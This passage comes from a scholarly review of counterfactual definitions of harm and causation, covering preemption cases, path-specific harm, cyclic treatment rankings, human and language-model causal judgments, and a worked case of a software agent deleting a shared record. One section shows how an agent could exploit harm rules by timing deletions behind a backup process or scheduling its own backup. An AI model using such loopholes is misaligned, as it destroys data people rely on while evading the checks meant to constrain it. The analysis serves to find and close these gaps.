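The drone's decision shows what can happen when a machine uses the but-for test to plan. Bombing saves the refugees if the target is the rebels' camp, and makes no difference to whether they live if it is their own. On the but-for comparison, then, bombing is never worse than not bombing. Suppose that the target is the rebels' camp with probability p, and that the default is not to bomb.

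| Camp that the bomb hits | What happens to the refugees | Without the bomb | Without the bomb, rebels' attack held off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rebels' (probability p) | Live | Die | Live |
| The refugees' (probability 1 − p) | Die | Die | Live |

With all paths included, Richens and colleagues' formula gives an expected benefit of p and an expected harm of 0. Increasing λ makes no difference, because it multiplies a harm of 0. The drone would bomb the camp even if the camp were 99 per cent likely to belong to the refugees.

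Blocking the path through the rebels' attack corrects the harm to 1 − p but reduces the benefit to 0, because the bomb could do good only by stopping the attack, and that effect runs along the blocked path. Neither setting gives the figures a human commander would presumably want, a benefit of p and a harm of 1 − p. To get both, the designer would have to block the path when calculating harm and include it when calculating benefit. This is easy to program, but the benefit and harm would then no longer add up to the difference in expected utility, as they do when both calculations use the same paths. H1 to H3 correctly find harm only in the second row, but they do not measure the good the bomb does in the first.

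### Who chooses the settings?

The first definition gives the same results in these preemption cases as holding a fact fixed, provided the user blocks the right path. Beckers and colleagues accept this but object that choosing the paths gives the modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results obtained". In the robbery, Alice's lawyer would include the path through Eve and report a harm of 0, while Bob's would block it and report a harm of 1, and both would have applied the formula correctly.

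Richens and colleagues reply that these choices are part of the question, not the definition. A medical researcher measuring a treatment's effect also has to specify the alternative treatment and whether to count indirect effects. The default utility is a choice of the same kind. They add that H2 avoids choosing paths only by accepting *any* set of facts that reveals a harm, and so finds harm where there is none.

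In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But under H2 we may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If the officer then attempts a rescue, the second sharpshooter doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives, so the officer harmed him by staying on the bank. H3 also holds, so the harm is strict.

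Beckers and colleagues do not defend this verdict. They describe a simpler version, in which an officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone. One of the soldiers is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told, so the victim dies whatever the officer decides. Giving the order seems to cause the death, and withholding it doesn't, although the two cases have the same structure. They call this a known problem for theories of causation, mention that norms might solve it, and set it aside. The case of the two bodyguards raises the same problem. A modeller who solves it by ranking how normal situations are has to choose the ranking instead of the paths.

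The two groups also disagree about default actions. By the first definition, an agent who takes the default action does no harm, because the formula compares the action with itself. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who prescribes the standard drug, which is the obvious default, has clearly harmed the patient if it sets off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline and need not be what the doctor ought to do. To determine whether the drug harmed the patient, they say, it should be compared with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues reply that if any action can be the default, calling it a default achieves little, and the question of whether the doctor caused harm remains unanswered.

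H1 to H3 do not need a default action because they consider every alternative in the model. But Richens and colleagues point out that treatment 1 then harms some patients, because they would have survived on treatment 2. In their model, 20 per cent of patients die after treatment 1. Four in five of them are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have lived if they had received it, so treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients. Treatment 2 also harms 16 per cent, because four in five of the 20 per cent it kills would have survived on treatment 1. The definitions therefore no longer capture the difference that doctors care about. We can restore it by allowing only one alternative, no treatment, but that amounts to choosing a default action.

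Some disagreements are about what harm is. Suppose that Alice steals money from Bob's credit card and his colleague Eve repays him in full. Bob ends up with as much as he started with, so if that amount is the default, H1 fails and Alice did not harm him. With the path through Eve blocked, the first definition gives a harm equal to the amount stolen. Richens and colleagues think this is right, because stealing from someone is harmful even if the victim is repaid. In another of their examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a golf club, and Eve robs him because he isn't carrying one. Richens and colleagues say that Alice merely failed to benefit Bob, while H1 to H3 imply that she harmed him.

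Beckers and colleagues accept their definition's verdicts in both cases. They treat harm as morally neutral, since forest fires cause harm too, and accuse their critics of confusing it with blame. This is a reasonable answer about the golf club, because causing a robbery by keeping one's own property can be harmful without being wrong. It is less convincing about the theft, because we can say that Bob was short of money until Eve paid him back without blaming anyone. Their definition leaves out this loss because it is based on a single final outcome. A model that recorded Bob's balance at several times could include it.

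Treating harm as morally neutral also makes it harder to use in a no-harm rule. Beckers and colleagues consider someone who must choose which of two children will live. Suppose she saves the first. If we hold fixed that the first child lives but imagine that she chose the second, both children survive. Her actual choice therefore strictly harms her, and choosing the second would have done so too. No agent in her situation could obey a rule against causing strict harm, so the rule would need a further principle about justified harm.

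### Three treatments in a circle

Both definitions are meant for judging an act that somebody has performed or is considering. Using harm to rank several options raises a separate problem, because the ranking can be circular. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm* that if we count a treatment as harmful to a patient whenever another would have given that patient a better result, treatment A can rank above B, B above C, and C above A.

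Their tuberculosis example uses invented figures and has six outcomes, ranked from worst to best: death (1), infection resistant to strong antibiotics (2), infection resistant to weak antibiotics (3), latent infection (4), cure with side effects (5), and cure without side effects (6).

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 get outcome 1, 5/6 get outcome 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get outcome 2, 1/2 get outcome 5 |
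| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get outcome 3, 1/6 get outcome 6 |

No trial can show how the same patient would have fared under both treatments, so we can only calculate a range for the proportion harmed. Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only if the patient gets outcome 2 on the antibiotics and would have had outcome 4 untreated. Half of patients get outcome 2 on the antibiotics. If none of them would have died untreated, the antibiotics harm that whole half. If the 1/6 of patients who would have died untreated are all in this group, the antibiotics harm the rest of the group, which is 1/3 of all patients.

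| Switch | Proportion who benefit | Proportion harmed |
|---|---|---|
| None to strong | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak to none | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

If a hospital switched treatments whenever the new one would benefit at least as many patients as it harmed, it would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. Each switch helps more patients than it harms, except in extreme cases where the two numbers are equal.

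Sawant and Stensrud explain that the circle arises because the count leaves out how much each patient gains or loses, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Giving harms more weight than benefits does not solve this, because a small harm still counts as much as a large one. They recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which always gives a consistent order once we choose a utility function. But the order depends heavily on that function. If we use the rank of each outcome as its utility, all three treatments score 3.5, and Sawant and Stensrud show that other utilities can produce any order.

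Their argument does not apply to every form of counterfactual harm. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility. Suppose a hospital switches treatments only if the expected benefit is at least 1 + λ times the expected harm, where λ is zero or more. The hospital may be too cautious to switch between two treatments in either direction. But each switch it does make raises expected utility by at least λ times the expected harm, so after a real gain, no series of switches can lead back to the original treatment. H1 to H3, by contrast, determine only whether there was harm. A regulator who ranked treatments by counting the patients harmed in each pairwise comparison could go round in a circle.

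Comparing expected utilities also has drawbacks. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same expected utility, so the comparison cannot explain why doctors prefer the one that never kills a patient who would have recovered. It also gives Alice no reason not to rob Bob, who will lose his clubs anyway. Sawant and Stensrud's example of a circle is artificial, since they say they built it to make the circle as clear as possible. It shows that such circles can occur but not that they are common.

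### What an agent's behaviour reveals about harm

Someone checking an automated system may want to know whether it expects its own actions to do harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can learn about this without looking inside the system. They assume that the system acts on an internal causal model and that this model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment the observer has seen.

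In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure affects their disease. Two different internal models fit all the observed results equally well. If the patients also start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure, the system will choose the first treatment under one model and the second under the other, so the observer cannot tell which it will choose.

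For harm, they use a version of the formula in which utility is either 1 for success or 0 for failure. The expected harm is then the probability that the default decision would have succeeded and the system's decision fails. Let s be the observed success rate of the system's decision and s₀ that of the default. If the system is grounded, the harm it expects to do must lie between these limits:

max{0, s₀ − s} ≤ expected harm ≤ min{s₀, 1 − s}

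The theorem in Bellot and colleagues has s where these limits have 1 − s, which appears to be a slip. If both decisions always succeeded, the printed version would give an expected harm of 1, even though nobody could be worse off.

For the two treatments that began the debate, s is 0.8 and s₀ is 0.5, so the expected harm lies between 0 and 0.2. The true values, 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, both fall within this range, so an observer with perfect survival statistics could not tell whether a system expected to kill patients who would have recovered untreated. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour reveals less about fairness than about harm. They measure fairness by how a person's results would change if that person had belonged to a different group. When utility runs from 0 to 1, the range for fairness is always one unit wide and always includes zero, so behaviour alone can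 never show that a system intends to be unfair.

A backup makes the limits on harm exact, but only for harm by the but-for measure. If a machine takes Bob's clubs when Eve would otherwise have taken them, he keeps them in neither case, so s and s₀ are both 0 and the expected harm by that measure must be 0. This result leaves out what the machine does to Bob directly. To find the expected direct harm, the observer would need evidence from occasions when Eve was not there.

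## Colliding balls and short stories: how people and language models judge preempted causes

Philosophers usually test a definition of causation by checking whether it matches people's judgments. *Causation*, an overview of the psychological research, reports "wide agreement" that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, and *Cause and Burn* cites three sets of experiments for the same conclusion. But in Northcott's survey, people accepted the first of two meteorites as a cause and did not accept four other events that also had backups. A repaired but-for test may therefore match people's judgments in only some of the cases that involve a backup.

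### Rocks, poison and bullets

Many of the experiments used short written stories. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) reviews several, mostly without giving figures. In one by Walsh and Sloman, two people throw rocks at a bottle or roll marbles at a coin, and one person's rock or marble hits first. The vast majority of participants named only that person as the cause. Chang found much the same with other cases of late preemption.

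Mandel told participants a story in which one assassin gives a man a lethal dose of poison, and a second runs him off the road, killing him before the poison takes effect. This is also late preemption. Participants named the crash as a cause more often than the poison. But when Mandel asked them to imagine changes that would have saved the man, they removed the crash no more often than the poison. So when people say what caused a death, they do not seem to be reporting what would have prevented it.

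In Spellman and Kincannon's study of symmetric overdetermination, two people independently shoot an enemy at the same moment, one in the head and one in the heart. In one version, the coroner finds that either shot alone would have killed him, and in the other, that both were needed. Participants called both shooters causes in both versions, but they gave higher causal ratings and longer jail sentences when either shot was enough. The but-for test gives the opposite result, since each shot passes only when both were needed. But opinion about overdetermination is less settled than this study suggests. Chang's participants gave only middling ratings to two rocks that broke a bottle together.

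Another of Walsh and Sloman's stories gave a result that Lewis and Halpern would not expect. Two people each try to remove a barrier so that a marble can roll on and hit a coin, and one of them succeeds. Most participants said that neither person caused the coin to land heads. This looks like early preemption, because the second person's attempt is over before the marble reaches the coin. The backup may not explain the answer, though, since the successful person removed an obstacle rather than pushing the marble. But in an experiment by Chang with no backup, people gave a mean rating of over 6 out of 7 to someone who removed a barrier and let a toy train knock over a house of cards. Lombrozo points out that the two studies also asked for judgements in different ways.

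Lombrozo's experiments suggest that people's causal judgements can depend on how they think about an event. Participants who thought about its goal or function based their judgements on counterfactual dependence and paid little attention to physical connections. Those who thought about its mechanism used both. This could matter in preemption, where the bottle's shattering depends on neither throw and the physical connection distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's.

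### Films of colliding balls

A written story has to tell readers what would have happened without the cause, which may influence their answers. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues used films instead in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), so viewers had to work this out themselves. In their main experiment, 41 people watched 32 films of three balls seen from above. They rated how responsible balls A and B were for ball E going through a gate or missing it, from "not at all" (0) to "very much" (100).

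| Film | What happens | Ball A | Ball B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late preemption | A knocks E in just before B would have | 92 | 4 |
| Overdetermination | A and B hit E together, and either was enough | 76 | 76 |
| Joint causation | A and B hit E together, and both were needed | 76 | 75 |
| Chain | B hits A, which knocks E in | 59 | 79 |
| Double prevention | B knocks A out of E's path | 3 | 39 |

Almost everyone rated the preempting ball close to the maximum and the backup ball zero. People disagreed more about overdetermination, where the average was 76 but most people gave each ball either about 50 or about 100. This partly supports Lewis's view that people have no clear judgement about such cases. The word "responsible" does not seem to have affected the results much, since people who instead rated whether each ball "caused" the outcome gave very similar answers.

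Gerstenberg and colleagues explain the ratings with a model in which people imagine the scene with something changed. A ball must first have made some difference, meaning that removing it would change when, where or whether E crosses the line. The model then applies three more tests to that ball.

- *Whether*: would the outcome have been different if this ball had been absent?
- *How*: would E have crossed at a different time or place if this ball had started from a very slightly different position?
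- *Sufficiency*: if the other ball had been absent, would this ball have made the difference between E's going in and missing?

The "whether" question is the but-for test. The "how" question comes from Lewis's theory of influence, and the sufficiency question, like his quasi-dependence, concerns what would happen without the backup. The backup ball would pass the sufficiency question, but the model doesn't apply that question to it because removing the ball doesn't change what E does. *Preemption in Singular Causation Judgments* criticises Cheng and Novick's earlier psychological model for treating every sufficient cause that is present as an actual cause.

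Across all 32 films, the "whether" question alone gave predictions that correlated with the ratings at 0.61. Adding "how" raised this to 0.82, and adding sufficiency raised it to 0.87. Even so, the full model underrates the preempting ball. Its fitted scores are about 11 points for every ball, plus up to 29 for "whether", 25 for "how" and 32 for sufficiency. The preempting ball gets full marks on the last two. But E would have missed in only 23 per cent of the simulations without it, so it gets just 7 points for "whether":

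11 + 7 + 25 + 32 = 75

Participants gave it 92. The same ball would have scored 97 without the backup, so people rated it almost as though there were no backup. A rival model that uses only what actually happened, such as whether one ball passed force to another, fits the 32 films less well (0.77) but comes closer on this one, predicting 80.

Gerstenberg and colleagues also discuss whether a cause is *robust*, but this does not clearly solve the problem. *How, whether, why*, an earlier analysis of the same films by Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, called a cause robust if the outcome would still have happened had the other balls started elsewhere. The preempting ball is very robust in this sense, which might explain its high rating. But the 2021 definition requires the ball to remain a but-for cause when the others are moved, and the preempting ball fails that requirement because the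 backup would usually still knock E in.

### A brick as the backup

People do take some backups into account. In another experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, 82 people watched films in which ball A hit ball B. Some pairs of films showed the same movements but had a brick in different places. In one film, A knocked B away from the gate, but the brick would have blocked B anyway. Participants did not think that A had prevented B from going through, but they did when the brick was out of the way.

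We can write this film as a causal model. Let A be 1 if ball A deflects ball B, K be 1 if the brick stops ball B, and M be 1 if ball B misses the gate. Then

K = ¬A
M = A ∨ K

The equations here are the same as in the assassins example. If we hold K at its actual value of 0 and remove ball A, ball B goes through the gate, so A caused the miss under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The participants' judgments instead matched the but-for test, under which A did not cause the miss.

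Halpern and Hitchcock's normality condition could make the definition agree with them, because balls do not normally roll through bricks. But a ranking that strict could also rule out Suzy's throw as a cause.

Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people leave unused causes out of their picture of the scene but keep unused obstacles. This explains why people remember the brick in films where A knocks B past it and into the gate. It explains less when B misses, because the brick is then a backup cause of the outcome people are judging. People may instead ignore a rival cause that is already on its way but take account of standing conditions. That would fit Northcott's stories about meteorites, gravity and the supply of coupons, but not his story about a goal that a player was about to score.

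The order of the questions also affected the causal ratings. Some participants first judged what would have happened without ball A, and then saw a replay with A removed. They later gave A very low causal ratings in several films where B would have gone in anyway. Participants who judged causes first gave somewhat higher ratings. The replay may have made the first group more certain about what would have happened, or the question may have focused them on whether A made a difference. If the second explanation is right, a judge who explains the but-for test to a jury may change what the jurors think caused the harm.

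### Trumping

None of these experiments tests trumping. Gerstenberg and colleagues say that it does not arise in their films and that their model would need extending to handle it. Removing either Merlin's spell or Morgana's does not change the outcome, so both fail the model's first step and get the same score as a ball that did nothing. The suggested extension would let the test remove several causes at once.

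The firm agreement about late preemption is no evidence that people would agree about the major and the sergeant. Viewers of the late preemption film can see which ball hits E, but when a soldier obeys two identical orders, nothing visible shows which one caused him to act. The time-lock safe would make a good experiment, because researchers could change when the circuit selects between the commands and see whether people's judgements changed too.

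### Language models

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tested whether language models judge causes as people do. Their benchmark, HCR-Bench, has 1,093 short stories, each with a yes-or-no question. The answers come from an older collection based on human experiments in 30 papers. Of the stories, 163 are originals or hand-made variations on them. GPT-4o wrote the other 930 by moving those stories to new settings while keeping their logic and answers.

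In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine, which is her job. Kate, who works in another department, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The question is whether Kate's not oiling it caused the breakdown, and the answer is yes. Either woman could have prevented the breakdown, so both omissions pass the but-for test and there is no preemption. The benchmark's overall scores combine different kinds of story, so they do not show how well a model handles backup causes.

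Zhang and colleagues compared asking a model the question directly with a procedure in three steps.

1. The model lists the events and the order in which they happened.
2. It decides whether each possible cause was necessary, sufficient, intended or a breach of a norm, and whether it was a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.
3. A fixed set of rules turns these judgements into a yes or a no.

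| Model | Asked directly | Steps 1 and 2 only | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2% | 60.8% | 65.0% |

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a historical record. The scores were low even for the time, since answering yes to every question would have scored 53.8 per cent. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged 65.75 per cent. This is low partly because the answer key records only the majority view, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a unanimous answer. A high score therefore shows that a model is good at predicting the majority answer, which may be wrong or held by only a slim majority.

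Step 2 introduces the Halpern–Pearl definition. Adding it to step 1 raised each of these five scores by less than three percentage points, and Claude still scored lower than when asked directly, because step 1 had lowered its score by almost five points. Most of the improvement came from the fixed rules in step 3. Step 2 also asks for several other judgements, so the results do not show whether the definition itself helped. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4, which had the highest score, relied heavily on whether an event was *necessary*, which is the but-for test, and made little use of the Halpern–Pearl judgement. The models only estimated whether an event met the definition and did not calculate it from equations. Zhang and colleagues say a more formal method is needed.

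When several events would each have been enough, the procedure handles preemption by counting the earliest as the cause. This gives the usual answer for Suzy and Billy, and for Merlin and Morgana. But in Mandel's story the poison came first, so the procedure would count the poisoning as the cause of a death in a car crash.

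## One harm by three routes: what each rule catches and misses

The tests are hard to compare when one example is about bullets, another about bottles and a third about spells, so this section uses a single harm that happens in three ways. Several teams share a record, and the only copy is in a storage system. A software agent, without permission, asks the system to delete the record, and it is lost. If the agent had not asked, someone else's clean-up process would have deleted the record anyway.

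Let A be 1 if the agent requests the deletion, C be 1 if the clean-up process does, and L be 1 if the record is lost.

In the *cancelled* version, the system carries out deletions at midnight. The agent files its request at noon, and this cancels the clean-up process, which would otherwise have filed the same request for midnight. The equations are

C = ¬A
L = A ∨ C

In the *late* version, deletions take effect at once. The agent deletes the record at noon, and the clean-up process arrives a second later to find it gone. Let DA be 1 if the agent's request removes the record, and DC be 1 if the clean-up process's request does. Then

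DA = A
DC = C ∧ ¬DA
L = DA ∨ DC

In the *outranked* version, both requests arrive at noon and wait until midnight. The system then compares their ranks and carries out only the higher-ranked one, which is the agent's. If either request is enough, the simplest equation is

L = A ∨ C

These are the equations for the two assassins, the two rocks and the two officers. The agent's request removed the record in all three versions, so any test on which that request is not a cause is wrong. The clean-up process plainly did nothing to the record in the cancelled and late versions. Its outranked request in the trumping version is harder to classify. Schaffer would not call it a cause, but Bernstein would call it a lesser sort of cause because the system chooses only at midnight.

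### Seven tests on one record

The table shows which of the two parties each test counts as a cause of the loss or, in the last row, as having done harm. We worked out the example and its results here from the definitions, assuming that each party can only request a deletion or do nothing. For path-specific harm, the record is worth 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, the default is to make no request, and we block any path that runs through the other party.

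| Test | Cancelled | Late | Outranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain but-for | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Causal chain | Agent | Neither | Neither |
| Time and manner | Neither | Agent | Neither |
| Quasi-dependence | Agent | Agent | Both |
| Influence | Agent | Agent | Neither |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Agent | Agent | Both, as parts of one cause |
| Path-specific harm | Agent | Agent | Neither |

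In the cancelled version, the causal chain runs through the agent's request, which is waiting in the queue at six in the evening. If that request had vanished then, the record would have survived, because the clean-up process had already stopped. In the outranked version, the other request is still in the queue at six, so the record would have been lost even if the agent's request had vanished. If the system instead discarded the lower-ranked request at noon, the case would be early preemption, as Bernstein says of the safe that selects a command at once, and the results would match the cancelled column.

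Describing the loss by its time and manner identifies the agent as the cause only in the late version, where the record would otherwise have lasted another second. Even there, a team that opens the record the next morning finds the same gap whoever made it. Treating the log entry "deleted by the agent" as part of how the loss happened would give the right answer in every version, but we would have to know who deleted the record before applying the test. Halpern and Pearl said this move "borders on cheating" in the bottle example.

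The influence test gives the right answer in the cancelled version because of the same waiting request. In the late version, moving the agent's request by a tenth of a second changes when the record disappears, while moving the other request by the same amount changes nothing. This result depends on the one-second gap between the requests. If they were a millisecond apart, ordinary network delays could have reversed their order, and it would be hard to dismiss that reversal as too distant to count. In the outranked version, the agent's only alternative was to stay silent, and the deletion would still have happened at midnight, so its request had no influence. It would have had influence if the agent could also have asked the system to archive the record.

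Path-specific harm fails in the outranked version for a different reason. In the cancelled version, we block the path from A through C, so C stays at 0 and the harm is 1. In the late version, we hold DC at 0 in the same way. In the outranked version, both requests arrive together and C does not depend on A, so there is no path from the agent through the clean-up process to block. Setting A to 0 leaves C at 1 and the record is still lost, so the harm is 0 whichever arrows the user selects.

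### Six models of the outranked request

The last two tests can give different answers if the model includes more detail about how the system works. The next table lists some possibilities, with results again worked out for this report. "Direct harm" means path-specific harm with the most incriminating choice of paths.

| What the model adds | Causes under modified Halpern–Pearl | Direct harm by the agent |
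|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each request is part of a cause | 0 |
| One log field naming the request carried out | Each request is part of a cause | 0 |
| Whether the clean-up request took effect | Agent's request | 1 |
| Whether the agent's was the only request | Clean-up request | 0 |
| Whether the deletion followed the agent's request alone, the clean-up request alone, or both | Each request is a cause | 1 |
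| The option of asking to keep the record | Agent's request | 0, or 1 if asking to keep it is the default |

The third row adds the counterpart of the sergeant's effective order, EC = C ∧ ¬A, with L = A ∨ EC, so holding EC at 0 makes the loss depend on the agent. The fourth row instead adds SA = A ∧ ¬C, with L = C ∨ SA. The record is then lost whenever the clean-up process makes a request, so nothing we can hold fixed makes the loss depend on the agent. Both variables describe the system accurately, but of the two, only adding EC makes the agent count as a cause.

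The fifth row uses a version of the forest fire in which Halpern adds three variables, one each for a fire due to lightning alone, the match alone, and both. With these variables, the lightning and the match are each a cause rather than just part of a cause.

The log field in the second row is the most natural thing for a real system to record, but it doesn't help. If we remove the agent's request, the record is still lost, whether we let the field change to the clean-up process or hold it at its actual value. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) warn against a similar variable for the rocks, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does, because both rocks might hit, or neither. That objection doesn't apply to a system that always carries out exactly one of the requests it receives, so a single field describes it accurately. Someone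 who wants the tests to identify the agent still has to split the field into separate yes-or-no variables.

The drawback of splitting it is that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on that variable, as Halpern (2014) points out in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*. His example is a bulb that can take power from either of two sources, depending on a switch. A variable for whether one route is working doesn't correspond to a separate part of the circuit, but setting it to 0 could stand for a faulty connection. Similarly, holding EC at 0 after removing the agent's request represents the system receiving only the clean-up request and ignoring it. This makes sense if a separate component carries out the requests and could fail.

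### Acquittals that an agent can exploit

When a rule clears an agent that caused the harm, it leaves a gap that the agent may be able to use, which makes this a different mistake from blaming an agent that didn't cause it.

Suppose an agent earns a reward g for each record it deletes and loses λ times the path-specific harm. In the cancelled and late versions the harm is 1, so deleting is worthwhile only if g is greater than λ. In the outranked version with the simple model, the harm is 0, so deleting is worthwhile for any positive g, however large λ is. An agent that controls the timing of its requests would score best by waiting for the clean-up process to file one. Under a rule based on causal chains, it would do better to leave the clean-up process running and get to the record a second earlier. An ordinary search for high-scoring plans would find these routes even if the agent did not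 intend to evade the rule. This is an inference from the formulas, and no one has observed it in a deployed system.

Such gaps do no damage if there is only one agent and it is right that a backup would have deleted the record anyway. They can do damage if two agents both follow the but-for test. The test allows each to delete the record if the other is going to, because its own request will then make no difference. If each expects the other to act, both can delete the record without breaking the rule, although it would have survived if both had held back.

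An agent can also supply its own backup. Suppose it schedules a clean-up process to remove a record at midnight, then deletes the record itself before the process runs. The clean-up process would have removed the record if the agent hadn't, and the agent would have deleted it even without scheduling the process. Neither act is a but-for cause of the loss, so a but-for rule that checks one act at a time would permit both. To find that the agent destroyed the record, the rule must compare what the agent did with doing neither. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts the deletion as a cause because it lets us hold fixed that the clean-up process removed nothing.

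The but-for test is also risky when an agent misjudges the backup. If the backup would have deleted the record with probability q, the expected harm by the but-for measure is 1 − q. An agent that overestimates q will underestimate this harm and may think its deletion nearly harmless when it is not.

### Findings of harm that make a rule too strict

Wrongly finding harm leaves no such opening, but it stops agents from doing useful work. Quasi-dependence wrongly finds that the clean-up process did harm in the outranked version, if Schaffer is right that an outranked request is not a cause. That may not seem unfair, since the clean-up process may not have been entitled to delete the record either, but other cases are clearer.

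Suppose the clean-up process is the only threat to the record and is due to delete it at noon. An indexing program locks the record for an hour, so the deletion fails. The clean-up process tries again at one o'clock and succeeds. The lock delayed the loss, so it counts as a cause under both the time-and-manner test and the influence test, even though it made the record last longer. It is also a cause under Lewis's causal chain, because the second attempt would not have happened without the lock, and by one o'clock the loss depended on the second attempt.

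The modified Halpern–Pearl definition can give the same result. Let K be 1 if the program locks the record, N be 1 if the record is deleted at noon, and P be 1 if it is deleted at one. If the clean-up process tries again only after meeting a lock, then

N = ¬K
P = K
L = N ∨ P

If we hold N at its actual value of 0 and remove the lock, nothing deletes the record at either time, so the lock was a cause of the loss.

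Halpern and Pearl found a similar problem with their own definition. In their example, a noise makes Suzy throw slightly later, though still before Billy, and under their definition the noise is a cause of the bottle's shattering. This result depends on supposing that Suzy's rock hits the bottle on time and the bottle stays whole. They solve the problem by letting the modeller list the *allowable settings*, the combinations of values that the tester may consider. In the record example, we could exclude the setting in which nothing locks the record and the noon deletion still fails.

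But the late version of the agent's deletion needs an equally strange setting. To show that the agent caused the loss, we hold DC at 0 and imagine that the clean-up process reaches an intact record but doesn't delete it. If we exclude all settings in which a working deletion fails, the lock is no longer a cause, but the agent's request becomes only part of one. The other part is the request that had nothing left to delete. So the modeller would need a reason to exclude one strange setting and allow the other.

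### Finding harm if any test does

The simplest response to the gaps is to count an act as harmful if it meets at least one of the seven tests. This rule counts the agent's act as harmful in all three versions, but so does quasi-dependence alone. The other six tests therefore change nothing in this example, and in other cases they can only add findings of harm.

The combined rule would forbid the indexing program's lock. It would also forbid a repair program from removing one damaged field to stop a checker from deleting the whole record. Suppose the record is worth 1 intact, 0.9 without the field and 0 if deleted. The repair leaves the teams better off by 0.9, but the record would have been worth 1 if neither program had changed it, so the path-specific harm is 0.1. The case has the same structure as that of the rescuer who dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder. A rule that forbids every harm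 found by any test does not weigh the benefit against the harm.

Richens and colleagues give some support for this worry. They compare their rivals' verdict on the drowning soldier to calculating the harm for every possible set of paths and keeping the largest figure. They also consider taking the largest harm over all possible default actions, and say this is undesirable in every example they explore. Neither remark is about combining different tests of causation, but a combined rule has the same fault, because one unfavourable calculation is enough for a finding of harm. In the case of the record, if any alternative action can be the default, the default could be making a spare copy the day before. Every agent with access to the record could have done that, so each would count as having harmed the teams by doing nothing.

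The combined rule might work better if it required the agent to ask a person before acting, instead of prohibiting the action, whenever any test finds harm. A mistaken finding would then take a few minutes of someone's time, although an agent that handles thousands of records could generate more questions than anyone can answer properly.

### Fixing the model in advance

A second response is to specify, before anything goes wrong, which variables and alternatives the model must contain. For the shared record, the specification could require separate yes-or-no variables for whether each process made a request, whether something cancelled the request, whether it found the record in place and whether it took effect. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the agent alone is then a cause in all three versions. The path-specific harm is 1 in all three, provided the specification also requires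 the user to block paths through other processes.

The model's alternatives also matter because, as with the two officers, a model can't represent the rule of rank if nobody in it can make a contrary request. Adding a request to keep the record lets the model represent a conflict between the two processes.

A fixed model would prevent some of the manipulation that the six models allow. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but they think some choices are better than others. In their example, an engineer blames a traffic accident on the road, an educator blames poor driver training, and a psychologist blames the driver's recent break-up. Each answer can be reasonable, and each needs different variables.

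They also suggest checking whether the verdict settles as we add variables. If it keeps changing, a lawyer can fairly object to our stopping at the seventh model. If it settles, we have a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. Halpern later proved that the verdict may never settle, because an event can switch between being a cause and not being one infinitely many times, even if every addition preserves all the relations among the existing variables.

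The normality condition removes this instability. Halpern shows that, under suitable assumptions about what is normal, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but can't turn it back. The proof covers the 2005 definition, not the modified one. If something similar holds for whatever definition a regulator adopts, extra detail can help only the party accused of causing the harm. That party would have a reason to keep adding variables after the event, which is an argument for fixing the model beforehand. This is an inference from Halpern's theorem, which doesn't address litigation.

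The specification also has to define what belongs in the background, because only variables inside the model can be causes in Halpern and Pearl's framework. Halpern illustrates this with Livengood's example of a district that votes overwhelmingly Republican, where Jack, a Republican, and Jill, a Democrat, both stay at home. If either of them could vote for any party in the model, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory. If their party preferences are fixed in the background, only Jill's abstention is a cause. Similarly, if a developer treated the agent's request as part of the background, the agent could not be a cause of anything.

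Halpern and Pearl discuss a plant that dies because Billy broke his promise to water it. Vladimir Putin did not water it either, and if the model includes that option, his omission is also a cause. They would exclude Putin as too ridiculous to consider, but not the owner's sister, who had a key and looked in on the house. Someone has to decide which of the many agents with access are like the sister, so that their omissions are considered as possible causes.

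The literature offers less guidance on who should make these choices. Beckers and colleagues say that applying their definition requires guidelines on reasonable variables, values and defaults, but they leave the guidelines to others and do not expect a unique correct model. In one of their examples, a system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system's result with what a human would have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only relevant alternatives are those that could have occurred under that policy.

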